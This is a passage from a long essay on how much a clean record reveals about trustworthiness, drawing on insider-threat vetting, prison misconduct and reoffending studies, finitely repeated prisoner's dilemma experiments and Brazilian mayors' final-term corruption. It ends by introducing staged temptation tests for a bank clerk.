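| 30% | 30,000 | 0.020% | 0.020% |
| 40% | 39,998 | 0.015% | 0.023% |

In the last row, which is close to the survey figures for American men, the people with arrests are the safer group.

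Even a far better check would flag mostly harmless people, because insiders are so rare. If it caught 90% of insiders and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, about 98% of the people it flagged would be harmless.

Rejecting everyone with a flag also prevents fewer incidents than it seems to. In the first row, the organisation would have to find 10,004 replacements, and one or two of them would be insiders even if all had passed the same check. The expected number of insiders would fall from 20 to about 16, and the organisation would have turned away 9,998 people who would have done no harm.

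Treating a flag as a reason to look more closely makes more sense. Interviewing all 10,004 people at $500 each would cost about $5 million. If the interviewers recognised three of the six insiders, and each would have cost the organisation $3 million, the interviews would prevent $9 million in losses. The weak point is the assumption that interviewers can recognise half of the insiders.

### Testing personality

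Psychological tests try to measure propensity itself instead of inferring it from an arrest. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) considered whether the US Department of Defense should test more, or even all, of its applicants. They worked for PERSEREC, the department's research centre on personnel security, and drew on unclassified research and interviews with nine experts.

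They concluded that personality does matter. Narcissism, psychopathy and a tendency to anger and resentment appear repeatedly in research on insiders. But much of that research consists of case studies of people who had already attacked their employers, which can't show how strong the link is or how narcissistic somebody has to be before an employer should worry. Some of the traits, such as introversion and narcissism, are also so common that a test for them would flag many harmless people. Martin and Mercer describe the extra risk from traits such as narcissism as slight.

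Applicants also have a reason to give misleading answers, and malicious applicants have the most. Baweja and colleagues cite research in which between 24% and 50% of job applicants deliberately distorted their responses. Some tests include questions that help detect distorted answers. An alternative relies on a clinician's judgment instead of the applicant's own answers, but takes three hours or more per person.

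The reviewers judged that testing every applicant would be premature and recommended concentrating on the most sensitive jobs. They also wanted to assess employees later in their careers if colleagues or supervisors raised concerns, because a person's risk changes over time. All the experts they interviewed favoured more testing than the department does now, and the reviewers noted that preventing even one attack would be a significant result.

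### When insiders turn

A check at hiring can detect an intention only if the applicant already has it. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders become active after joining, and that fewer join with hostile intentions. In a 2013 study of insider cases by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which Martin used to head, only about 6% of the insiders had joined in order to abuse their access.

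PERSEREC has found much the same among American spies. Katherine Herbig's reports for the centre cover about 200 Americans involved in espionage since 1947. Most of those with a security clearance decided to spy after receiving it, and few are known to have sought the job in order to spy. Aldrich Ames joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. Ana Montes, an exception, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she worked for 16 years until her arrest in 2001.

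Most known insiders turn after joining, but that doesn't mean anyone might turn. CERT's parent institute, the Software Engineering Institute (2006), compared sabotage with espionage in a study with PERSEREC. According to Shaw and colleagues, most of the saboteurs and spies studied had personal characteristics that added to the risk, such as a history of breaking rules. Stressful events, including punishment by the employer, also added to the risk. That fits the view that events tempt only some people, but this study, too, lacked a comparison group.

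The figures on timing may understate how often people try to infiltrate organisations, because applicants rejected after a background check never become insiders. Infiltrators may therefore be rare partly because employers look for them. Those backed by a hostile state may also be harder to catch than employees who act on impulse. Even so, if most insiders turn against their employers only after being hired, the clerk's manager can learn little about her current intentions from a background check done more than eight years ago.

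### People who got the job despite a record

Two studies compared employees who had criminal records with colleagues who did not. In one, Dylan Minor, Nicola Persico and Deborah Weiss used data from a company that helped other firms hire sales and customer-service staff. Employees with a record stayed much longer and were less likely to resign, perhaps because they had fewer other job options. Those in sales were more likely to be fired for misconduct, but there was no clear difference in customer service.

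This suggests that a record is a warning sign in some jobs but not others. Sales staff may have more opportunities to cheat, for example by inventing orders to earn commission. If so, the result fits Wikström's theory. But managers may also watch people with records more closely.

Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader studied a much larger employer, the US military, using the records of 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. The military normally rejects people with a felony record but can grant a waiver after examining the applicant's whole history. It was no more likely to discharge recruits with felony waivers than other recruits for the reasons that usually worry employers, and it promoted them faster and to higher ranks.

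These recruits were not typical of people with felony records. An officer who approves such an applicant has presumably seen other strengths, such as good test scores or several years without trouble. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of careful review than about criminal records. Recruits also have less privacy and more supervision than people in most jobs, so their good conduct is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a job with little supervision.

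Neither study measured sabotage, espionage or large frauds, which are too rare to compare in this way. Baweja and colleagues suggest studying how personality relates to more common misconduct at work. That would give researchers enough cases, but the people who often arrive late or quarrel with coworkers may not be the ones who steal data.

### What vetting can still do

Some insiders would not have been hired if someone had checked their background. Shaw and colleagues describe a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The firm that supplied him claimed to have investigated his background. When the agency did its own check, it found earlier convictions and an investigation into sabotage at his previous employer. By then he had worked there for two months and had tried to sabotage the servers he managed. In another case, a systems administrator facing charges for sabotaging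 a financial firm's servers soon found work at a second financial firm through a recruiter. The second firm learned of the charges only because the agent who had arrested him heard about the new job.

These were direct warnings about the same kind of conduct in the same kind of job, so they are much stronger evidence than an old arrest for drunkenness. An employer can act on them without rejecting thousands of harmless people.

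Vetting can also expose infiltrators. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American, about $70,000 while he sought US government jobs. He applied to the CIA and hid these contacts during its screening. He never got the job, and in 2011 a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

A background check may deter some people from applying. Martin and Mercer list deterrence among the aims of personnel security, both for outsiders who want to get in and for staff who might be tempted later. The Danish audit letters show that people change their behavior when they expect to be checked. The size of the effect on job applicants is unknown, because employers have no record of the people who stay away. For the same reason, an employer can't measure the full value of its checks by how well they predict misconduct among the people it hired.

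An employer can use the first check as the starting point for later ones. Martin and Mercer distinguish measures that an organisation takes before it trusts someone from those it takes afterwards, such as access controls, monitoring and ways for colleagues to report concerns. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs they studied had worried somebody beforehand, for example through lateness, arguments or poor work, and that in 31% of cases other people knew something about the insider's plans. Many employees who are late or argue will never harm anyone, so these signs are better reasons to talk to somebody than to dismiss them. Dismissal was also the most common trigger for sabotage.

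Some precautions, such as closing departing employees' access, do not depend on predicting who will become a threat. In 26% of the sabotage cases, the insider attacked after leaving, through access the employer had failed to close.

The manager could repeat the clerk's background check before her promotion and every year after it. He would learn of a new conviction or a court judgment over an unpaid debt, but not of a gambling debt she has kept secret.

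## Whether good conduct in prison predicts conduct after release

Prisons restrict people more tightly than banks restrict their clerks, and nearly all prisoners are eventually released. A prisoner can't burgle a house or drive home drunk, but he has plenty of chances to fight, smuggle or refuse an order, and officers are there to report him if he does. Unlike the record of the clerk at the vault, who had no chance to steal, his record may show how readily he breaks rules. But the rules, the temptations and the penalties will all change when he leaves.

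### Why parole boards read prison files

Judges in many American states used to set a minimum and maximum sentence and let a parole board choose a release date between them, as judges in Pennsylvania still do. The board wanted to know whether a prisoner had reformed, and most of what it could see of him since the trial was his conduct in custody. Releasing well-behaved prisoners early also helped prisons keep order.

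By the 1970s critics were arguing that conduct in prison did not predict conduct after release. A prisoner who behaves well while other people decide when he eats and sleeps may only have learned to live in prison, and anyone who knows that a parole board will read his file has a reason to behave. In 1974 the legal scholar Norval Morris proposed that boards stop predicting who was fit for freedom and instead test prisoners by gradually giving them more of it. Maine stopped offering parole to new prisoners in 1976, and in 1984 Congress voted to end it for federal crimes.

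In 1982 Michael Gottfredson, who later wrote *A General Theory of Crime* with Hirschi, and Kenneth Adams tested the critics' empirical claim on federal prisoners. They first allowed for the risk each prisoner presented before he served his sentence. A young man with ten convictions is more likely than most both to break prison rules and to reoffend, but the board already knows about the convictions, so the useful question is whether his prison file adds anything. Gottfredson and Adams found that, after this adjustment, infractions in prison still had some relation to offences after release. They thought that critics who simply denied this were avoiding harder questions, such as whether it is fair to hold someone longer because of a prediction.

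A Massachusetts study of 705 people paroled in 1985 used the parole board's risk form to make the same adjustment. Misconduct in prison was more closely related to reoffending among high-risk prisoners than among other prisoners.

### What breaking the rules predicts

Most later research agrees that prisoners who break the rules reoffend more. In *Does Inmate Behavior Affect Post-Release Offending*, Cochran, Mears and colleagues (2014) matched Florida prisoners who had broken rules with similar prisoners who had not. The rule-breakers were more likely to reoffend, especially if their misconduct was violent, but this held only for adults. Misconduct may be too common among young prisoners to predict well which of them will reoffend. Cochran and Mears later tracked infractions over each prisoner's whole sentence and found that the pattern also predicted reoffending after they allowed for other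 risk factors. A board may therefore learn something from whether a prisoner's misconduct stopped or continued, as well as from the total.

The largest of these studies covers 63,772 people whom Ohio imprisoned between 2008 and 2012. Silver and Nedelec (2018), in *Ensnarement During Imprisonment*, sorted them by how often a disciplinary board had punished them over time. More frequent punishment predicted a higher chance of returning to prison one, two and three years after release.

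*The correlation between prison misconduct and reoffending* (Płochocka and Nomikos, 2026) linked the disciplinary and criminal records of 38,669 people in England and Wales. The sample came from evaluations of a course for prisoners with at least a medium risk of reoffending, so it doesn't represent all prisoners. Over six months, 32% of the sample had at least one proven adjudication (a guilty finding at a disciplinary hearing). Their odds of reoffending within two years of release were 2.5 times those of the others. For violent misconduct, the figure was 2.4.

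The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so comparing odds makes a difference look larger than comparing percentages does. The study's totals imply that about 61% of those with an adjudication reoffended (odds of roughly 1.5), compared with about 38% of those without one (odds of roughly 0.6).

Much of this gap reflects differences in risk that the prison service already knew about. It gives each offender a risk score, calculated mainly from age and criminal history. Among prisoners with similar scores, those with an adjudication had only about 1.6 times the odds of reoffending of those without. The ratio was lower in every risk band than in the whole sample, as one would expect if prior risk explained part of the relationship. Płochocka and Nomikos nevertheless conclude that prior risk did not confound the relationship, because the ratio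 was nearly the same in the low, medium and high bands. Each band also covers a wide range of scores, so using narrower bands might reduce the ratio further.

Age again made a difference, with a ratio of 2.1 for prisoners aged 18 to 25 and 3.2 for those over 50. Unlike in Florida, misconduct did predict reoffending among young prisoners, though less strongly than among older ones.

Two studies from Catalonia appear to disagree. Jorge Rodríguez-Menés and colleagues (2022) studied 4,524 offenders, only some of whom went to prison. Courts don't choose whom to imprison at random, so the researchers estimated four equations together to allow for unmeasured differences between those who went to prison and those who did not. Misconduct in prison still predicted reoffending. The researchers think misconduct partly reflects problems people bring into prison and partly reflects poor adjustment to being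 there.

Cid and Martí (2026), in *Imprisonment or release*, found no significant link between disciplinary trouble in prison and return to prison. They followed 407 people for an average of nearly four years after release and compared the 13% who said they had often been in disciplinary trouble with the rest. At any given time, those who had often been in trouble had a 36% higher risk of going back to prison for a new offence. But with so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 27% lower and two and a half times as high, so the study is too small to contradict the others.

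### What a clean prison record is worth

Parole boards see more well-behaved prisoners than troublesome ones, so they need to know how much good conduct should reassure them. The English and Welsh figures allow an estimate. The second row of the table applies the ratio of 1.6 to a hypothetical group whose risk scores already suggest that 45% will reoffend.

| | Before the board sees the prison file | After a clean six months | After at least one adjudication |
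|---|---|---|---|
| Board knows nothing else about the prisoner | 45% | 38% | 61% |
| Board already knows his risk score | 45% | 41% | 53% |

An adjudication for misconduct changes the estimated risk of reoffending about twice as much as six months without one, because only about a third of prisoners have an adjudication. A clean record is so common that it is weak evidence about any one prisoner. In Ohio, 71% of prisoners fell into the group that Silver and Nedelec call "Abstainers". If the risk score is known, good conduct lowers the estimate by only about four percentage points, and roughly two in five well-behaved prisoners go on to reoffend.

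These figures may understate the value of a longer clean record. Płochocka and Nomikos counted only six months, so someone who fought throughout the rest of a long sentence could still appear clean. Clean records also reflect more than luck. Prisoners averaged 0.77 adjudications each, and if these had fallen at random, about 46% of prisoners would have had none. In fact 68% had none, so prisoners, or the wings they lived on, must have differed a good deal.

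Good conduct in prison reassures so little partly because prison can remove what drives a person to offend. In Cid and Martí's study, each extra point on a scale of drug use before prison raised the risk of return to prison by about a third. A man who stole to pay for heroin may be no trouble while he can't easily buy any, but he will have the same dealers when he goes home. Prisoners were also poor judges of their own chances of staying out. About 85% said they had stopped offending or decided to stop, but they were no less likely to go back to prison than those who were unsure.

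### How much of the record is the prison's doing

Prison rules forbid much that is legal outside. In England and Wales, a prisoner can face an adjudication for disrespect or for an unauthorised transaction with another prisoner, while the most serious crimes, such as murder, go to the police. Whether a prisoner swears at officers may therefore not show whether he is inclined to steal or commit fraud.

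Still, some of the same factors lead people to break both prison rules and the law. Gonçalves, Gonçalves and colleagues (2014) combined 90 studies of male prisoners and found that earlier prison misconduct, aggressiveness, impulsiveness, antisocial traits and being young were among the strongest personal predictors of infractions. Gottfredson and Hirschi would have expected this. But infractions were also more frequent in prisons with more gang activity.

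A prisoner's file shows only the misconduct that staff choose to write up, and an officer can settle an argument with a quiet word instead of a report. The Prison Policy Initiative (2025), an American group that campaigns against mass imprisonment, reviewed the disciplinary policies of all 50 states and concluded that staff could easily abuse them. A clean file may therefore mean that a prisoner behaved well, that he broke rules only when nobody was watching, or that officers liked him and chose not to report him.

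The prison a man is sent to also has a large effect on his misconduct. *The Effects of Prisons on Inmate Misconduct and Later Outcomes* (Caceres Bravo, 2024) compares men who entered 26 Pennsylvania prisons between 2010 and 2020. The men compared arrived in the same month with similar offences, sentences and risk assessments, but went to different prisons partly because of where beds were free. Going to a prison in the tenth that most encouraged misconduct, rather than the tenth that least encouraged it, roughly doubled a man's minor infractions. To check that differences between the men did not explain this, Caceres Bravo also looked at prisoners who moved between prisons. Before the move, their misconduct followed the same trend whichever kind of prison they were going to, and afterwards it changed by about as much as the estimates predicted.

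The effect on crime after release was much smaller. Men in the worst tenth of prisons were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return within five years with a new sentence, a rise of 11%. If a change of prison doubles a man's infractions, he looks twice as badly behaved to a parole board, but the increase is very weak evidence about his future. Misconduct can also delay parole, and these men served about three weeks longer than they would have in the best tenth.

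An earlier experiment in California supports the distinction between behaviour in prison and behaviour after release. It randomly varied how the state assigned 561 men to higher- or lower-security prisons. Higher security made no difference to violence in prison, but men held under it were more likely to return to prison after release. A board that looked only at recorded violence would have seen no difference between the two groups.

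Delays in release also complicate the comparisons. A prisoner who loses his chance of parole is older when he leaves, which should make him less likely to reoffend. He may also leave without supervision, while a better-behaved prisoner on parole can go back to prison for missing a curfew. Any study that counts every return to prison will then understate how well good conduct predicts avoiding new crimes. Caceres Bravo found that men from the prisons with more misconduct returned more often for new crimes but less often for parole violations, and that their total rate of return was not significantly different.

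Silver and Nedelec suspect that punishment itself does harm. Ohio may isolate a prisoner who breaks the rules or remove him from rehabilitation programmes, and they argue that losing such opportunities can make it harder for him to stop offending. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Prisoners Who Are Sanctioned More Are More Likely to Re-Offend*, a press release about the study, reports their advice that prisons punish less often and less severely, and give punished prisoners more access to programmes and visits.

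Criminology's two explanations of repeat offending are also relevant here. If Silver and Nedelec are right, well-behaved prisoners do better after release partly because they escaped punishment in prison, and not only because they were less inclined to offend. A clean file would still help a parole board predict what a prisoner will do, but it would be a poorer guide to his character. Two men with the same character could end up with different prospects because one had a stricter officer. The Ohio results can't show whether punishment itself makes prisoners do worse, because those who are punished more have usually misbehaved more.

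### What the hope of parole does

If early release depends on good conduct, prisoners who intend to reoffend have as much reason to behave as anyone else. The economist Ilyana Kuziemko examined this incentive in a 2013 study of Georgia, which had abolished parole for certain offences. Prisoners who lost the chance of parole broke more rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and returned to prison at a higher rate than prisoners whom the change did not affect.

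The first result is that some prisoners who behaved well while parole was available would have misbehaved without it, and nothing in their files showed this. This makes it harder to judge a prisoner's character from their file.

Abolishing parole increased reoffending, however, which suggests that parole had done more than teach prisoners to put on a show. Some who took a course to impress the board may have benefited from it anyway. Parole could therefore make a clean prison record weaker evidence of what a prisoner was like when he arrived, while also making him less likely to reoffend after release.

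Smaller rewards, such as the extra privileges many prisons give to prisoners who behave, raise the same issue. In *The effects of reward systems in prison*, Elbers, Van Ginneken and colleagues (2022) noted that little was known about whether these systems change prisoners' behaviour and attitudes, because hardly anyone had reviewed the research.

### Time outside before the sentence ends

Some prison systems let prisoners out part of the time before full release, which lets the authorities see how they behave around shops, old friends and bars. England and Wales call this release on temporary licence, and Canada calls it temporary absence. It can last a few hours, a working day or a weekend at home. Catalonia also has open prisons, whose residents spend weeknights inside and the rest of their time in the community under supervision.

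Research generally finds that prisoners who get temporary release, open prison or parole are less likely to reoffend or return to prison. In 2018 Joseph Hillier and Aidan Mews reported for the Ministry of Justice that prisoners in England and Wales who had more temporary releases reoffended less. Maaike Helmus and Marguerite Ternes reported similar results for temporary absences in Canada in 2017. In Cid and Martí's study, people who had moved to an open prison or to parole had a 63% lower risk of returning to prison at any given time than those who stayed in an ordinary prison until their sentence ended. No other feature of imprisonment or release made a significant difference.

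Prison authorities choose which prisoners to grant leave. Suppose they have 1,000 prisoners, grant leave to 400 who have a 20% chance of reoffending, and refuse the other 600, who have a 40% chance. Even if leave has no effect, those who received it will reoffend half as often. Cid and Martí allowed for age, criminal history, drug use and other known risk factors, but the authorities may also have considered things that no questionnaire measured, such as how a prisoner spoke about his victim.

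Failure during early release adds a further bias. Someone who used drugs or got arrested while in an open prison could be sent back to an ordinary one. Cid and Martí interviewed people a few months before their sentences ended, when many of those who had failed would have been back among the ordinary prisoners. The group on open regime or parole was therefore partly selected for not having failed. The true effect of gradual release is probably smaller than 63%, though Cid and Martí argue that supervisors have a real influence through help with work, housing and drug problems.

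The authorities' choice of who gets leave matters less if the aim is to predict who will reoffend than if it is to find out whether leave reforms people. A parole board can reasonably trust a prisoner more because the authorities chose him and he came back, whichever of the two facts is more predictive. To learn what conduct on leave adds to the prediction, researchers would need to compare prisoners who returned late, drunk or not at all with prisoners who also had leave but gave no trouble. In England and Wales, more than 99% of temporary releases pass without a recorded breach, so a single uneventful afternoon in town is almost no evidence of how a prisoner will behave after release.

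Good conduct over several months in an open prison is stronger evidence than good conduct in a closed one, because residents have real chances to offend on many of those days. It is still weaker evidence than good conduct after release. Until their sentence ends, residents know that one arrest can return them to a closed prison, and some behave well for that reason.

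## Cooperation that ends when the last round comes

Residents of an open prison know the date their sentence ends. Economists study such deadlines with repeated games, in which the same people face the same choice many times. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two traders swap goods by post every week. Each can cooperate by sending what he promised, or betray the other by sending an empty box. The table shows what one of them earns in a week.

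| | The other trader cooperates | The other trader betrays him |
|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **He betrays** | 2 | 0 |

Each trader earns 1 more by sending an empty box, whatever the other does. If they trade only once and care only about money, both will send empty boxes and earn nothing, although they could have earned 1 each. If they expect to trade for years, a trader who cheats this week gains 1 now and risks losing 1 in every later week.

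### Reasoning back from the last round

Now suppose both traders know they will trade exactly 20 times. In week 20 there is no later trade to protect, so both cheat. In week 19, each knows the other will cheat next week whatever happens now, so he gains nothing by being honest and cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to week 18, and so on back to week 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. It predicts that the traders never cooperate and earn nothing, although honest trade would have earned them 20 each.

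The argument needs strong assumptions. Each trader must be sure that the other cares only about money, sure that the other is equally sure of him, and so on without end. Both must also know when the trading stops. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. This is one reason to expect better conduct from someone in a permanent job than from someone whose contract ends on a known date.

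### Why an opportunist imitates an honest partner

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) relaxed the other assumption. In their main model, the first trader thinks there is a small chance, say 10%, that the second plays "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying whatever his partner did last time. Such a trader is honest as long as his partner is. If the second trader doesn't play tit for tat, he is an opportunist.

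With the payoffs above, the argument runs as follows.

1. If the second trader cheats a partner who cooperated the week before, he gives himself away, because a tit-for-tat player never does that. Backward induction then applies to the weeks that remain, and both earn nothing more.
2. The first trader can cooperate until he is cheated and cheat from then on. This earns him 1 a week against a tit-for-tat player and costs him at most 1 in total against an opportunist. With n weeks left, he can therefore expect at least 0.1 × n − 1, which is well worth having if n is large.
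3. An opportunist who copies tit for tat earns almost as much as his partner, because their totals never differ by more than 3. He too can expect a sum that grows with n.
4. If he cheats now, he gains at most 2 and then nothing. If he cooperates, he can expect at least 0.1 × (n − 2) − 6. The second figure is larger whenever n is more than 82.

The opportunist is therefore certain to behave honestly as long as more than 82 weeks remain. That figure depends on the payoffs and on the 10%, but not on how long the relationship lasts. If the traders will deal with each other for 1,000 weeks, he is honest for at least the first 918. Kreps and colleagues add that their limit is loose, and in one of their examples nobody should cheat until the last round.

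During all those weeks the first trader "infers nothing" from the second's conduct, as Kreps and colleagues put it. An honest man and an opportunist are both certain to have a clean record, so the first trader's estimate stays at 10%. The bank clerk's manager learned just as little from the clerk's 100 months, but the clerk had no chance to steal, while the opportunist in this game could cheat every week and chooses not to. A clean record can therefore be uninformative even when somebody had real chances to misbehave, because an opportunist with a long future to protect will pass them up.

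Cooperation can continue even when the partner isn't fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case where the first trader knows that the second is an opportunist, but the second is not sure that the first knows. The second keeps acting honestly in the hope of deceiving the first, who acts as if deceived because he benefits too. Two people may therefore deal fairly with each other for years even though neither is fooled by the other.

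The result depends on what kind of honest person the partner has in mind. When one trader may enjoy mutual cooperation but everyone knows the other cares only about money, both cheat throughout in the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by departing). When either trader may enjoy mutual cooperation, there can be long cooperation or none at all. In the tit-for-tat version, cooperation has to follow.

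### Spending a reputation

The traders' stakes are the same every week, but in ordinary life some matters are much larger than others, so an opportunist can choose when to stop behaving well. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show that he is reliable only by what he does. That person benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate information or useful services, and in some circumstances he benefits from exploiting it. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend on small matters until somebody trusts him with a large one.

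In a simple example, an opportunist earns 1 unit of pay per round for 20 rounds. If he steals, his employer finds out and he loses all his later pay. He treats each chance to steal as the last he will get, so he steals whenever he would gain more than the pay he would lose.

| Round | Later pay at risk | A chance worth 5 | A chance worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10 | 10 | Refuses | Takes it |
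| 16 | 4 | Takes it | Takes it |

Suppose the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the employee is an opportunist and sees him refuse the 5 in round 10. An opportunist and an honest person would both refuse it, so the estimate stays at 10%, however many such refusals the employer sees. If the employee refuses the 12 in round 10, or the 5 in round 16, the estimate falls to zero, because no opportunist of this kind would refuse either.

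In practice the employer cannot be so sure which moment is right. Imagine 100 employees, of whom ten are opportunists, and five of those ten secretly plan to leave after round 12. In round 10 these five have only 2 to lose, so they take the 5. The other five refuse, as the 90 honest employees do, so opportunists make up about 5.3% of those who refuse. The employer now learns something from a refusal, but only because some opportunists planned to leave sooner than he thought.

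The opportunist may also refuse one theft because he expects a chance at a larger one. In round 16 he would take the 5 if he thought it was his last chance. If he believes that a chance to steal 12 may come in round 19, he can earn 3 while he waits, then steal the 12 and lose only the final round's pay. Waiting is the better choice even if he thinks that chance is only 10% likely. Sobel's hidden enemy behaves in much the same way, so a refusal late in the game does not prove honesty either if a larger prize may still be coming.

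The clerk's remaining rounds are the months she expects to stay. Suppose her job pays $1,000 a month more than any other job she could get, and the bank would certainly notice a false invoice for $5,000 and dismiss her, but would not prosecute. If she plans to stay for 100 months, stealing would cost her $100,000 in extra pay. Once she has fewer than five months left, she would gain by stealing, though her character and the size of the invoice are the same. A bank that pays its clerks well, or promises them a generous pension, gives opportunists more reason to behave, so it learns less from a clerk's clean record. The bank's risk is greatest when a clerk has decided to leave and has told nobody, as when employees copy their employer's data before they resign.

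### Where cooperation breaks down

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a game with a known end, but laboratory players have cooperated in such games since the first experiments. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each against changing anonymous opponents. They let the students believe that nobody would meet the same opponent twice, but each in fact played only within a group of six. They presented the choice as setting a high or a low price. Each player earned 60 pfennigs if both chose high and 10 if both chose low. If only one chose low, he earned 145 and the other lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their decisions by intercom and wrote down their reasons.

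At first, few pairs cooperated for long. From about the 13th game onwards, nearly all cooperated until shortly before the end, when one student chose the low price and neither cooperated for the rest of the game. Selten and Stoecker worked out the round in which each student meant to defect first, using round 11 for those who never meant to. The average fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. Their explanation is that a student whose opponent defects earlier than he himself had planned to may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. Three of the 35 students had a policy of cooperating to the end unless the opponent defected.

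Selten and Stoecker did not think the reputation theory explained this. If it were a full explanation, beginners would have cooperated until near the end from their first game, but the students had to learn to cooperate and only afterwards discovered the advantage of stopping early. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found it a good predictor.

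Part of the disagreement came from the way researchers measured cooperation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 players and ran a new one at New York University. In all of them, players came to use threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round or an earlier betrayal and defecting from then on. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they stopped, early cooperation rose, which hid that their thresholds were moving to earlier rounds. In the new experiment's most cooperative version, the most common breaking point moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

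The new experiment had games of four and eight rounds, and each length was played with a small and with a large temptation to defect. The table's second column gives the share of partners who would have to be conditional cooperators for cooperating to be worthwhile, if all the others always defected. The last two columns cover the 16th game onwards.

| Game | Cooperative partners needed | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the last round |
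|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, large temptation | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 rounds, small temptation | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, large temptation | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, small temptation | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Hardly anybody cooperated in the last round of any version. In the first round, between 20% and 88% of players cooperated, depending on the version, although they all came from the same university. Early cooperation therefore depended much more on the length of the game and the size of the temptation than on the players. Cooperation requires the same share of cooperative partners in the two middle rows, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. Embrey and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more in longer games because they can gain more by cooperating, not because they find it harder to reason back through more rounds.

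People also seem to anticipate the effect of a known last round. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they thought their partners would do. The players' answers were generally accurate, and they expected behavior to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games without one.

### The same players for a month

Selten and Stoecker could not say whether the breaking point would have kept moving earlier until nobody cooperated, because their students had played for only about four hours. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues followed 94 online recruits over 20 weekdays in August 2015. Each played up to 400 ten-round games against randomly assigned partners, with payoffs in the same proportions as the two traders'.

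For the first week the players behaved as the students in Bielefeld had, and the first betrayal came earlier each day. After about day 7 it stopped getting earlier, which seems to be because there were two kinds of players. Fifty-eight came to defect first, on average at about round 8. From day 7 onwards, the other 36 cooperated for as long as their partner did in at least 80% of their games. They earned clearly less than the rest on every day but the first. In a survey afterwards, 33 of the 36 said they had intended to cooperate in this way.

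Both groups behaved much the same in the first six rounds of each game and could be told apart only in the last three or four. Even those rounds could mislead in the first days, when more people looked like steady cooperators than turned out to be, so a study of a single session would have overestimated their number. One player said he cooperated at first, noticed that his partners kept cheating in the final rounds, and began to defect himself, first in the last round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth. He may not have been an opportunist when he started, and the other players' cheating helped make him one.

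Mao and colleagues simulated play over a longer period. Without any steady cooperators, cooperation disappeared within 400 games. When 40% of players were steady cooperators, it lasted for at least 4,000 games, because the others did better by waiting until near the end to cheat than by cheating at once. The tipping point was about 10%. In a similar test, Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative players from their own simulations, which made only a limited difference.

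The 40% is unlikely to hold elsewhere. A pair cooperates to the very end only if both are steady cooperators, so if 40% of players are, about 16% of games should have no defection, which is roughly what Mao and colleagues saw. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment only 3% or 4% of choices in the last round were cooperative, which by the same reasoning puts steady cooperators at no more than about 20%. In Bielefeld, three in 35 were steady cooperators. The temptation was greater there, since a student who defected alone in the last round gained 85 pfennigs, compared with about one US cent in the month-long study. Some of the 36 also gave selfish reasons, saying that cooperation was the rational policy in such a long experiment. It is hard to guess how many of the 36 would have turned down $5,000.

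### Mayors in their final term

Elected officials provide a test with more at stake, because a politician with a term limit knows exactly when voters will stop judging him. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2010) used audit reports on Brazilian local governments and found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% fewer resources than mayors who could not. That means final-term mayors misappropriated about 37% more. In an earlier paper, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, Ferraz and Finan (2007) had estimated 57% more, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

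The gap was wider where the courts were less likely to punish corruption, as the 20-round example would suggest. A mayor who may go to prison still has something to lose after his last election. The gap was also wider where people had less access to information. That is more surprising, because voters can punish only the corruption they hear about. Perhaps final-term mayors still fear exposure where people are well informed.

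The study compares different mayors, and those in their final term have already been re-elected. If voters had removed the worst thieves, the re-elected mayors would be more honest than average, and the true effect of the last term would be larger than 27%. If experience in office had taught them how to steal, the true effect would be smaller.

Mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated about 27% less than mayors in their final term, so the prospect of re-election restrained them only in part. Because many dishonest mayors stole without waiting for their final term, a clean first term is more informative than it would be if dishonest mayors imitated honest ones perfectly. Voters deciding on a second term still have to allow for the dishonest mayors who did wait.

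## Testing trust with staged temptations and gradual access

Voters can learn how a mayor behaves in a final term only by giving him one. The clerk's manager can find out with less risk what she does when she has a chance to steal. He can stage a chance and have somebody watch in secret, or let her sign alone for small sums and gradually raise the limit.

In a staged test, the colleague with the second key might pretend to take an urgent call and leave the clerk alone in the open vault. An auditor has already added $200 to one bundle of banknotes without changing its label. The clerk can report the surplus or keep it, a choice she never had in 100 months under dual control.

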